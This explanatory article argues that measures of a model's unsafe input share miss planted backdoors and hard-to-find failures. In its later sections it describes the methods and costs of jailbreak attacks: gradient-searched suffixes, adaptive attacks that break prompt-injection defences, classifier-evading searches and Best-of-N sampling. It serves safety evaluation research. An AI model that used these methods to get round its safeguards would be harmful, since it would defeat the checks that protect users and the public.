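# Why measures of how much input space is unsafe miss failures an adversary has deliberately planted

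## How the unsafe share of an input space is measured

The unsafe share of a machine-learning model is the fraction of its possible inputs on which the model violates its safety specification. Engineers use this figure to compare models, guide training and argue that a system is reliable enough for service. It works well when inputs arrive by chance. It can mislead badly when an adversary has planted a failure, because the failure may take up almost none of the input space and the adversary can still trigger it at will.

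Mathematically, a trained model is a function $f$ that maps each input $x$ in an input space $X$ to an output $f(x)$. For an image classifier, $X$ contains every possible grid of pixel values, most of which look like random noise. For a language model, it contains every sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) up to some maximum length. A safety specification names the outputs that must not occur, often only under stated conditions. For example, an aircraft system must not report a clear path while another plane is closing in, and a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent. The unsafe region $U$ is the set of inputs whose outputs break the specification.

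Turning a region into a share takes a weighting. An input distribution $\mu$ is a rule saying how likely each input is, and the unsafe share under that rule is the probability that an input drawn from it lands in $U$:

$$\mu(U) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}[\,x \in U\,].$$

One can weight all inputs equally, by how often they appear in a test suite, or by how often real users send them. This choice can change the unsafe share enormously, even though the same inputs are unsafe.

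A backdoor is a deliberate change to a model that makes it behave differently only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of text, a pattern of pixels, a date or a situation. The backdoor's builder usually inserts it through the training data or the weights, and can even lock it with a cryptographic key.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes jailbreaking as an adversarial user designing prompts to draw objectionable content out of a language model. This requires no tampering with the model, because the user is looking for a weakness that ordinary training left behind.

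### Volumes and counts

Classical verification of neural networks gives a yes or a no. Either every input in some set $I$ produces an output in an allowed set $O$, or at least one does not. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, put a proportion in place of the yes or no. They start from the preimage $f^{-1}(O)$, the set of all inputs that the network maps into $O$, and define a quantitative property $(I, O, p)$, which holds when

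$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(f^{-1}(O) \cap I\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(I)} \geq p.$$

Here $O$ is the set of permitted outputs, so at least a fraction $p$ of $I$ is safe and at most $1-p$ is unsafe.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a small network takes a vehicle's position on a two-by-two square and picks one of four parking lots, one in each quadrant. Let $I$ be the quadrant of the first lot, let $O$ be the outputs that rank the first lot highest, and let $p = 0.9$. The property then holds if the network assigns at least 90 per cent of the positions in that quadrant to the right lot. The property does not specify where the remaining tenth lies, so it could be a thin strip along the border, which would matter little, or a solid block in the middle.

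Computing the preimage exactly is infeasible for all but small networks, because the number of regions on which the network is linear grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The method instead fills the preimage with non-overlapping polytopes (flat-sided shapes) that provably contain only compliant inputs. Their total volume is a lower bound on the preimage's volume, so the property is proved once that total reaches $p$. An outer approximation could not prove the property, because it would count some non-compliant inputs as compliant.

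Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count the failures directly. Their setting has a precondition $\mathcal{P}$, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition $\mathcal{Q}$, which describes the forbidden outputs. The violation rate is

$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{|\{x : \mathcal{P}(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{Q}(f(x))\}|}{|\{x : \mathcal{P}(x)\}|},$$

with inputs rounded to some number of decimal places so that there are finitely many to count.

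The exact algorithm from Marzari and colleagues uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier as a subroutine. It first checks whether a box of inputs contains any violating point. If not, the whole box is safe. If so, it checks whether the box contains any compliant point. If not, the whole box is unsafe and its full size goes into the count. If the box holds both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. Marzari and colleagues run this on a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output must never fall below zero. At a resolution of 0.01, the algorithm finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 input pairs violate the requirement, a violation rate of 87.7 per cent.

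The procedure is simple but very slow. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took between three and four hours with two inputs, and had not finished after a day with five. Better engineering will help only to a limited extent, because the counting problem is #P-complete. NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists, when a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and #P covers the corresponding problems of counting the solutions. The proof uses an earlier construction that turns a logical formula into a network whose violating inputs correspond one to one with the formula's solutions, so a fast way to count violations would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any such formula.

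Approximation faces a related obstacle. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, point out that no efficient randomised method can estimate such counts to within a fixed factor unless two complexity classes, NP and RP, are equal, which most theorists doubt. An estimate that is right to within a fixed factor must be zero exactly when no violating input exists, so estimating the unsafe share this accurately is at least as hard as finding out whether any input is unsafe.

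An interval of fixed width takes less computation, and Marzari and colleagues compute one with a method called CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the input box so that roughly half of a sample of known violations falls on each side, keeps one side by a coin toss, and stops when the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. It then doubles the count once for every cut and multiplies the result by a safety factor $2^{-\beta}$. The smallest result from $t$ runs is a lower bound on the violation rate with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\beta t}$, whatever the quality of the cuts. The same procedure applied to the compliant inputs gives an upper bound.

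With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the confidence exceeds 99 per cent. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, using one safety property that 34 of the networks break. For one of those 34, the violation rate lies between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent, whereas a yes-or-no verifier would have returned a single counterexample.

Those settings also limit the method's resolution. The safety factor $2^{-0.02}$ is about 0.986, so the upper bound on the violation rate cannot on average fall below about 1.4 per cent, even for a network with no unsafe inputs. That resolution is adequate for comparing collision-avoidance networks, but an unsafe region a billion times smaller than that would leave the interval unchanged.

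### Robustness to random disturbance

The other main family of measures looks at the neighbourhood of a single input. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly and the camera then adds a little noise. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of a model at $x$ as the chance that a random disturbance of size at most $\gamma$ leaves the output unchanged:

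$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{x'}\left[f(x') = f(x)\right],$$

where $x'$ follows a stated distribution over the points within distance $\gamma$ of $x$. With a uniform distribution this is the violation rate turned round. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, note that the violation rate and the robustness score add up to one, and that exact counting, which would give both precisely, remains practical only for networks of around 300 neurons.

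The rival notion, adversarial robustness, allows no exceptions: one bad point within distance $\gamma$ is enough to fail the model at $x$. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, wanted something less severe, since training against the worst case costs accuracy on ordinary data and a great deal of computation. They fix a tolerance $\rho$ and count the model as robust at $x$ if

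$$\Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) \neq y\right] \leq \rho,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ the random disturbance. They state their aim openly, which is to measure robustness while "ignoring regions of insignificant volume". Their argument is that a few rare events account for most of the cost of worst-case training, and that adversarial examples seem to live in thin, low-volume parts of the data space. On a standard image set their training method beat the alternatives by six percentage points at making models robust to 99 per cent of disturbances. The remaining one per cent is outside the target by design.

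That is a sensible bargain with nature, provided one knows the distribution of the disturbances. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, observe that in practice one rarely does, and that researchers have mostly assumed Gaussian or uniform noise for convenience. Their measure takes the lowest robustness over a whole set $P$ of admissible distributions:

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x,y) = \inf_{\omega \in P}\ \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \omega}\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = y\right].$$

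The new measure is provably at least the adversarial score and at most the ordinary probabilistic score for any distribution in $P$. It also provably equals the adversarial score if $P$ contains every distribution, including those that put all their weight on a single disturbance.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on how the disturbances are chosen. Wang and colleagues tested one network on CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, keeping the permitted size of disturbance the same throughout. Its predictions stayed correct 97 per cent of the time under uniform noise, 76 per cent under the most damaging distribution their method could learn, and 0 per cent under a standard set of deliberate attacks.

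### What a share is good for

These measures are well suited to small controllers that read noisy sensors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, study a controller that lands a simulated rocket stage on a platform at sea. The controller takes nine numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and its own previous commands) and sets the main engine and side thrusters. One safety requirement is that it must command a correction when the rocket leans too far to one side. The sensors report $x + w$, where $x$ is the exact state and $w$ is Gaussian noise, so the useful quantity is the probability that the command is still safe.

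To bound the probability of safe behaviour, Li and colleagues divide the input space into boxes, use a verifier to classify each box as wholly safe, wholly unsafe or undecided, and calculate each box's probability from the noise distribution. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The algorithm then splits the undecided box with the highest probability and repeats. On one ACAS Xu network, this put the probability of safe behaviour between 92.4 and 99.2 per cent, which proves that unsafe inputs carry at least 0.8 per cent of the probability. The bounds were looser for the rocket controller, with about 8 per cent of the probability still undecided in the best case reported and about 65 per cent in the worst.

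With a good bound, a reliability engineer can easily calculate how often failures will occur. If each reading has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe command, and a descent involves a hundred independent readings, then about one descent in ten thousand will contain an unsafe command. Zhao relates these figures to metrics already used in safety standards, such as the probability of failure per demand for a system that acts only when called upon, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. A regulator can compare that number with a threshold, which doesn't need to be zero.

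Marzari and colleagues also list using the unsafe share to rank networks that all fail a yes-or-no check, and to reduce the violation rate during training. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) mentions further uses when the method also finds the unsafe region, namely debugging, adding training data from that region, and steering a deployed system away from it.

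The assumption of chance also shapes the rocket and aircraft experiments. To save time, Li and colleagues discard boxes below a minimum size, one part in 100,000 for the aircraft networks and one in 1,000 for the rocket. The discarded boxes stay in the undecided remainder, so the bounds remain correct, but the algorithm never searches inside them. This is a good way to save time when the concern is sensor noise, but it would skip an unsafe region that somebody had deliberately made tiny.

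### When the share tracks the risk

Let $P$ be the distribution of the inputs a model actually receives, and let $h(x)$ be the harm done when it receives $x$, which is zero outside $U$. The expected harm per input is $\sum_{x \in U} P(x)\,h(x)$. The unsafe share is $\sum_{x \in U} \mu(x)$. The two are proportional under three assumptions:

1. Inputs arrive according to the weighting used for the measurement, so that $P = \mu$.
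2. Failures are about equally harmful, so that $h$ is roughly constant on $U$.
3. Nobody chooses inputs in order to hit the unsafe region.

The rocket controller comes close to meeting all three conditions. The noise has a measurable distribution, the failures are all of one kind, and no adversary controls the wind.

The assumption that all failures are equally harmful is the easiest to overlook. A language model might sometimes make a tasteless joke and very occasionally give working instructions for a weapon, and both count as unsafe. If the jokes are a thousand times as frequent and the instructions a million times as harmful, the instructions account for nearly all the expected harm but almost none of the unsafe share.

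The assumption that nobody aims inputs at the unsafe region is part of the assumption about arrival, since an attacker's inputs do not follow $\mu$ either. It is listed separately because the remedy is different. If real traffic merely differs from test traffic, one can collect more data and correct $\mu$. But if a person picks inputs by knowing where $U$ is, then $P$ depends on $U$, and when retraining moves the unsafe region, the inputs move with it. Wang and colleagues prove that, for small disturbances, the probabilistic measure becomes the worst-case measure once the opponent may choose any distribution, including one that always delivers the same disturbance. Zhao likewise assigns proportions to reliability in benign surroundings and worst-case measures to security.

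### A ten-token phrase

Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is perfectly safe except for a backdoor that someone has planted. One particular ten-token phrase at the start of a prompt triggers it, whatever follows. If all token strings of a given length are weighted equally, the unsafe share is the fraction of them that begin with that phrase.

Each of the ten places must hold exactly the right token, which happens with probability 1/50,000, and the remaining places do not matter. So

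$$\mu(U) = \left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{-47}.$$

The share of prompts that contain the phrase at a fixed position does not depend on the prompt's length. If the phrase can appear anywhere in a thousand-token prompt, the share increases by a factor of at most 991, the number of places where the phrase could start, and is still only about $10^{-44}$.

A tester sending a billion random strings per second would take, on average, about $10^{38}$ seconds to hit the phrase at the fixed place, or about $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe. The person who planted the phrase can type it and get the forbidden behaviour on the first attempt, then do so again.

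Each token added to the trigger phrase divides the unsafe share by 50,000, while the attacker has to type only one more token. An attacker can therefore make the share as small as they like without weakening the attack, so keeping the unsafe share below a fixed positive limit, however small, does not rule this attack out.

### Ordinary English is just as rare

The trigger may not be the only reason a share of $10^{-47}$ is misleading. We can check this by applying the same measure to ordinary prose.

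Suppose that at each point in a sensible English text, about 100 of the 50,000 tokens would continue it acceptably. This figure is generous and only illustrative, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Sensible texts of 100 tokens then make up $(1/500)^{100}$, or about $10^{-270}$, of all strings of that length. A model that failed on every sensible English prompt of 100 tokens, and on nothing else, would therefore have a far smaller unsafe share than the model with the ten-token backdoor. This happens because almost all of the input space is gibberish, so a uniform weighting almost entirely measures behaviour on gibberish.

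An unsafe share for a language model means very little without a stated distribution over prompts. If prompts are weighted by how often real users send them, the model that fails on English has an unsafe share close to one, as it should. The backdoored model's share becomes the probability that an ordinary user opens with the trigger phrase, which is still close to zero for ten random-looking tokens. If the trigger is instead something like a date, the share could be zero throughout testing and rise to nearly one on that day.

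Researchers who measure language models do name their distributions, but they face a further complication. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, with 10,000 answers sampled for each. For every model, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose steadily as more answers were sampled. The definition of an unsafe input therefore needs its own threshold $\tau$, so that an input belongs to $U$ if the probability of a forbidden output exceeds $\tau$. $U$ may include most harmful requests when $\tau$ is zero and be nearly empty when $\tau$ is one half.

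*BEAVER* (2025) measures risk as the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$ has a chance of producing a bad output that provably exceeds a set threshold. It counts undecided prompts as harmless. On a distribution of adversarial prompts designed to extract private information, at least 42 per cent were risky for each of five models, with 95 per cent confidence. The high figure depends on choosing a distribution that resembles the threat, because those prompts would make up a negligible fraction of all token strings.

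Levy and colleagues take a similar approach to text, but only test inputs close to a given sentence. They replace some of its words with others close in meaning and measure how consistently the model classifies up to 1,000 such variants.

Specifying the distribution that inputs are drawn from corrects the assumption about how inputs arrive, but the measure still assumes that nobody deliberately chooses inputs to trigger a failure. A distribution of known attacks contains a planted phrase only if whoever compiled it already knew the phrase, and a distribution of everyday traffic contains it only by accident.

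### Counting among inputs that carry the trigger

If the trigger is known, there is a more useful number. Let $T$ be the set of inputs that contain it. The unsafe share splits into two parts:

$$\mu(U) = \mu(T)\,\mu(U \mid T) + \mu(\bar{T})\,\mu(U \mid \bar{T}),$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the set of inputs without the trigger. In the ten-token example $\mu(T)$ is about $10^{-47}$. Whether the backdoor works every time or never, the total moves by no more than that. All the information about how well the backdoor works is in the conditional share $\mu(U \mid T)$, and multiplying by $\mu(T)$ destroys it.

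Baluta and colleagues measured this conditional share with a tool called NPAQ. They used binarized networks, whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, because one can translate such a network into a logical formula and use software to estimate how many solutions it has. The networks read handwritten digits as ten-by-ten images of black or white pixels. Baluta and colleagues gave each network a trojan, or backdoor, meant to make it report a digit of the attacker's choosing when the image contained the trigger pattern. The trigger fixed four pixels and left $2^{96}$ ways to fill in the others, too many to try one by one. NPAQ estimated how many of these images received the attacker's label, to within a factor of 1.8 and with at least 80 per cent confidence.

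Baluta and colleagues compared this measure with the usual test of a trojan, which stamps the trigger on a set of real digit images and records the success rate. The two results were sometimes close, as with one network that sent 74 per cent of the stamped test images and 70 per cent of all possible trigger-bearing images to the chosen digit. Another network succeeded on 77.70 per cent of the test images but only 0.19 per cent of all possible ones, a gap far larger than the estimation error. They saved each of their 20 trojaned networks at three stages of training, and the same stage was the most effective on both measures for only half of the networks.

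Which of the two figures matters depends on the distribution of images. NPAQ weights every image equally, and most images of a hundred random pixels look like noise. The 77.70 per cent figure matters to an attacker who wants to stamp the trigger on real handwriting. The 0.19 per cent figure shows that the trojan does not carry over to arbitrary images, which would matter to an attacker who could not control the rest of the image. Baluta and colleagues mention a weighted count as a possible extension, which would let the analyst specify which images are likely.

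Either way, the conditional figure measures how reliably the backdoor works for whoever holds the trigger. NPAQ needs the trigger's pattern and position to compute it, and the NPAQ paper presents the count partly as something an attacker could use to improve a trojan. An auditor who has found the trigger can also use the count to learn how much damage the backdoor could do, but an auditor who hasn't has no set $T$ to condition on and is left with the overall share.

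## Unsafe inputs that are rare but can be found by search

Ordinary training leaves small regions of inputs on which a model fails, even when nobody has planted them, and people with no inside knowledge regularly find them. The share of inputs that are unsafe does not predict how easily people will find these inputs, which depends on distance and search effort. Distance is how much an ordinary input must change before the model fails on it. Search effort is how many tries, or how much computing time or money, a person needs to find an unsafe input with the knowledge and access they have.

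An unsafe region may occupy a negligible share of the input space and still lie very close to almost every input. Random sampling may never hit it, but a search can find it with little computation if the model's outputs indicate which changes to an input bring it closer to the region.

### Random and chosen steps

A linear classifier sorts inputs by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. Its decision boundary is flat, so the shortest path from $x$ to the boundary is parallel to $w$ and has length $t = |f(x)|/\lVert w \rVert$. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) calculated how much longer a step in a random direction must be to cross the boundary.

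Suppose the input has $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, like a grey image 100 pixels square, and the boundary is 0.05 away. A step of length 0.05 in the right direction reaches it. A random step of length $\eta$ makes progress only through its component along $w$. That component is usually small, because the step spreads its length over all 10,000 dimensions. It is close to normally distributed with standard deviation $\eta/\sqrt{d}$, so the chance of crossing is

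$$\Pr[\text{cross}] \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt{d}}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a random step of length 1 this is $1 - \Phi(5)$, or about 3 in 10 million, even though the step is twenty times as long as the chosen one. For a random step of length 0.1, still twice the distance to the boundary, the chance is below $10^{-600}$.

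A random step must be about 2.15 long to have a 1 per cent chance of crossing, 43 times the length of the chosen step. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers this ratio grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, for any fixed chance of crossing below one in twelve.

For the same unsafe region at the same distance, the number of tries an attacker needs depends on what they can see. Someone who can read the weights already knows $w$ and needs none. Someone who sees only the score $f(x)$ can recover $w$ with 10,001 queries, one at $x$ and one after nudging each coordinate in turn. Someone who takes random steps of length 1 needs about 3.5 million tries on average.

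Fawzi and colleagues also measured the gap between deliberate changes and random noise on images of handwritten fours and fives, each scaled to length 1. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that flipped the answer had an average length of 0.08, while random noise could reach a length of 0.97 before it flipped more than 1 per cent of answers. A more flexible cubic classifier was harder to fool, with lengths of 0.24 and 2.51, but the gap was still about tenfold.

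The distance to the nearest error can also vary while the error rate stays at zero. Fawzi and colleagues give an example using images of a single vertical or horizontal line, in which the vertical-line images are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, but a faint change in brightness flips its answer. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction also gets every image right, but flipping its answer requires a visible change to the line. In a version with four pixels, the required changes were 0.1 for the linear classifier and 0.71 for the quadratic one.

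### Errors close to almost every input

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and researchers have long disagreed about why their rare errors lie so near to ordinary inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the question on an artificial problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Every data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere.

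They then found errors by search. They started from a correctly classified point, moved it in small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and returned it to its sphere after each step so that it remained a valid example of its class. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

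This follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Suppose errors make up 1 per cent of the inner sphere, which has radius 1. No arrangement puts them farther from the other points on average than a single round cap, which we can place at one pole. In three dimensions, a point on the equator would be about 1.27 from the edge of this cap. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, and a random point's height above or below it is typically about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A cap that holds 1 per cent of the surface therefore extends down to a height of about 0.10, and a typical point has to move only about that far to enter it.

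Gilmer and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds for every model on this problem. If $E$ is the set of errors on the inner sphere and $\mu(E)$ its share, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With $n = 500$, an error share of 1 per cent gives 0.10 and an error share of one in a million gives 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer thus only doubles the distance that the bound allows. They trained 60 networks, using three architectures and various amounts of data, and found distances close to the bound whenever errors were common enough to count.

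A simpler network in the same paper shows how a model can be almost perfect on average but wrong in most directions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between about 0.59 and 1. In one trained network, 394 of them lay outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-11}$. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. For a point on a single axis, the classification depends on only one coefficient, and the network can misclassify the point if that coefficient is outside the range.

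More training did not necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect set of coefficients and trained it further. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps their search could find errors again. Training minimizes the average loss, which barely changes when the network makes a mistake along one axis.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a more general form of the geometric argument. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any set that is not too small, whatever the set's shape. The argument can fail for a vanishingly small set.

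The result on spheres may not apply to real data either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors that covers 1 per cent of the distribution of handwritten digits and lies 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary trained network had a lower error rate, 0.7 per cent, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Geometry alone would have allowed a much larger distance, so something about the network or its training must explain why the errors were so close. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the result on spheres as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain adversarial images by itself.

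Even on the spheres, the errors are avoidable. The ellipsoid network reached a perfect solution when trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest amount of data and links points that lie within a threshold distance of one another. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ are nearly always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a well-chosen threshold links the points of the inner sphere and leaves those of the outer sphere isolated. The resulting classifier makes almost no errors, even under attack.

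### Jailbreak suffixes

Text doesn't allow small nudges of this kind, because tokens are discrete. The number of tokens an attacker has to add is a natural counterpart of distance. A jailbreak suffix is a short string, often gibberish, that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) showed that a computer could find such suffixes reliably. The search starts with an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens and repeatedly tries changes to it. At each step, it keeps the candidate that scores best on a numerical measure of how close the model is to complying. It ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so it tried about 256,000 of the roughly $10^{94}$ suffixes of that length possible with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

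The gradual score makes the search feasible. Consider the ten-token phrase from the previous section, which a random guess would match with probability $10^{-47}$. If some score rose each time one more token was right, an attacker could find the tokens one at a time, with at most 50,000 tries for each and 500,000 in all. Real scores are less reliable because the effect of one token depends on the others, but the search can still work if they point in roughly the right direction often enough.

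Zou and colleagues compared four search methods for making the open model Vicuna-7B produce specified harmful strings exactly. Each method had 20 adjustable tokens and ran for 500 steps. Their own method succeeded on 88 per cent of the strings, an earlier one on 25 per cent, and the other two on none. The unsafe region was the same for all four, so a tester using either of the methods that failed could easily have concluded that it was empty.

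The suffixes also worked on requests and models that the search had not used. One suffix, optimised on 25 harmful requests to the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, worked on 84 of 100 new ones. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues could not see. When they tried several suffixes per request, at least one worked on 86.6 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9 per cent of those to GPT-4, but only 2.1 per cent of those to Claude 2.

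A search of this kind does badly when the score is erratic. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) tried a short version, aimed at degrading performance, on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it token by token. Within 50 steps, the attack clearly harmed two conventional models, and its score rose steadily. On the diffusion models, the score fluctuated and the attack failed. Longer suffixes, larger search budgets and attacks designed for diffusion models might still work, so this result is evidence about how difficult the search is, but little evidence about whether unsafe inputs exist.

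### Searches against recent models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call gradient-based suffix search unreliable on language models and recommend methods that work directly on text, such as having a second language model propose and revise attacks. Using a mixture of methods, they broke 12 published defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

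Several of the 12 defences protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, make the user's own task more explicit. Nasr and colleagues found that a fixed set of known attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against these two defences, while a search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The low rate for known attacks was therefore almost no guide to how hard it was to find a new one.

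Companies now use separate classifiers to detect and block dangerous exchanges. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that can get past them, guided only by whether each request was blocked. It found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many requests) against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, costing $330. Against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5, it needed about 800,000 queries and $210. On a simpler test classifier, it made progress much faster than randomly sampled text did.

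Those prices leave out months of research, and Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. UK AISI, the British government institute where they work, announced the attack as part of a responsible disclosure process. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested the same attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The attack evaded the classifiers in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5 per cent, so the search finds a region where the model is still competent.

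The cost of finding unsafe inputs varies widely between models. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Those two models may still have unsafe inputs that FAR.AI's tests did not find.

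In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (November 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When one short, fixed piece of text was added, it complied with up to 99.4 per cent. Both figures measure the unsafe share for the same kinds of request, and an attacker can choose which one applies by adding the text or not.

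Once someone has found an unsafe input, others can use it with much less effort. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so anyone who had read about it could use it without searching. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that a scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, grades how easy a jailbreak is to deploy separately from its scope and the capability it provides.

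### An attacker who only samples

Some attackers follow no score and simply keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

With $p = 10^{-5}$, an attacker who makes 100,000 tries succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and one who makes 300,000 succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A tester who stops after 1,000 tries has only a 1 per cent chance of finding an unsafe input.

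The unsafe share is the right measure for this attacker if it is weighted to match how the attacker generates tries and multiplied by the number of tries the attacker can make. A share of $10^{-5}$ is dangerous when the attacker can automate many tries, but a share of $10^{-47}$ is safe against any feasible amount of sampling.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested the strategy on 159 harmful requests. They made random surface changes to each request, such as altered capitalisation, and resubmitted it until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries. The attack worked on 89 per cent of requests to GPT-4o and 78 per cent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6 per cent of the time, while trying 100 altered versions succeeded on 41 per cent of requests.

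Most of these successes were partly luck. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted text prompts that had worked, they got a harmful answer again only about 30 per cent of the time. The sampling had mostly found inputs that were more likely than usual to cause a failure, and whether those count as unsafe depends on the threshold $\tau$ in the definition of the unsafe region.

If every request had the same chance per try, the success rate would climb much faster than it did. A rate of 41 per cent after 100 tries corresponds to $p \approx 0.005$, which would give more than 99 per cent after 1,000 tries. Sonnet's rate was still only 78 per cent after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues describe the slower climb with the formula

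$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where ASR, the attack success rate, is the fraction of requests broken within $N$ tries, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A curve through Sonnet's figures at 100 and 10,000 tries has $b \approx 0.28$, and would reach about 88 per cent at 100,000. When they fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries, its forecasts for up to 10,000 were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

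The approximate power law is probably a by-product of averaging over requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and notes that similar curves arise when requests have different chances of success per try. Attacks succeed early on the easy requests and the hard ones remain, so progress slows even though the chance for each request stays constant. To forecast far beyond the tested range, a developer therefore needs to know how those chances are distributed, especially near zero.

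All of these calculations assume that the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires some randomness in the prompts, the model or the defence. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100,000 times amounts to one try. The paper recommends checking for this by counting how many of the $N$ responses are distinct.

Combining sampling with searching can also reduce the number of tries needed. Hughes and colleagues placed a prepared text before each request to Sonnet. Used alone, the text worked on only 6.3 per cent of requests. When they combined it with sampling, they needed 274 tries to reach a success rate that had taken 6,000 without the text. The text had moved the sampling to a part of the input space where unsafe inputs were far more common.

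### Adversarial sparsity

Some attackers can do more than sample inputs at random but can't search the whole input space. They might be able to alter only some features of an input, or try only some kinds of change. For them, the number of unsafe inputs matters, as well as whether any exist. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, give the example of a defence that removes 99 per cent of the dangerous perturbations around every image. It would score zero on a worst-case test, the same as no defence, because one dangerous perturbation is enough to fail.

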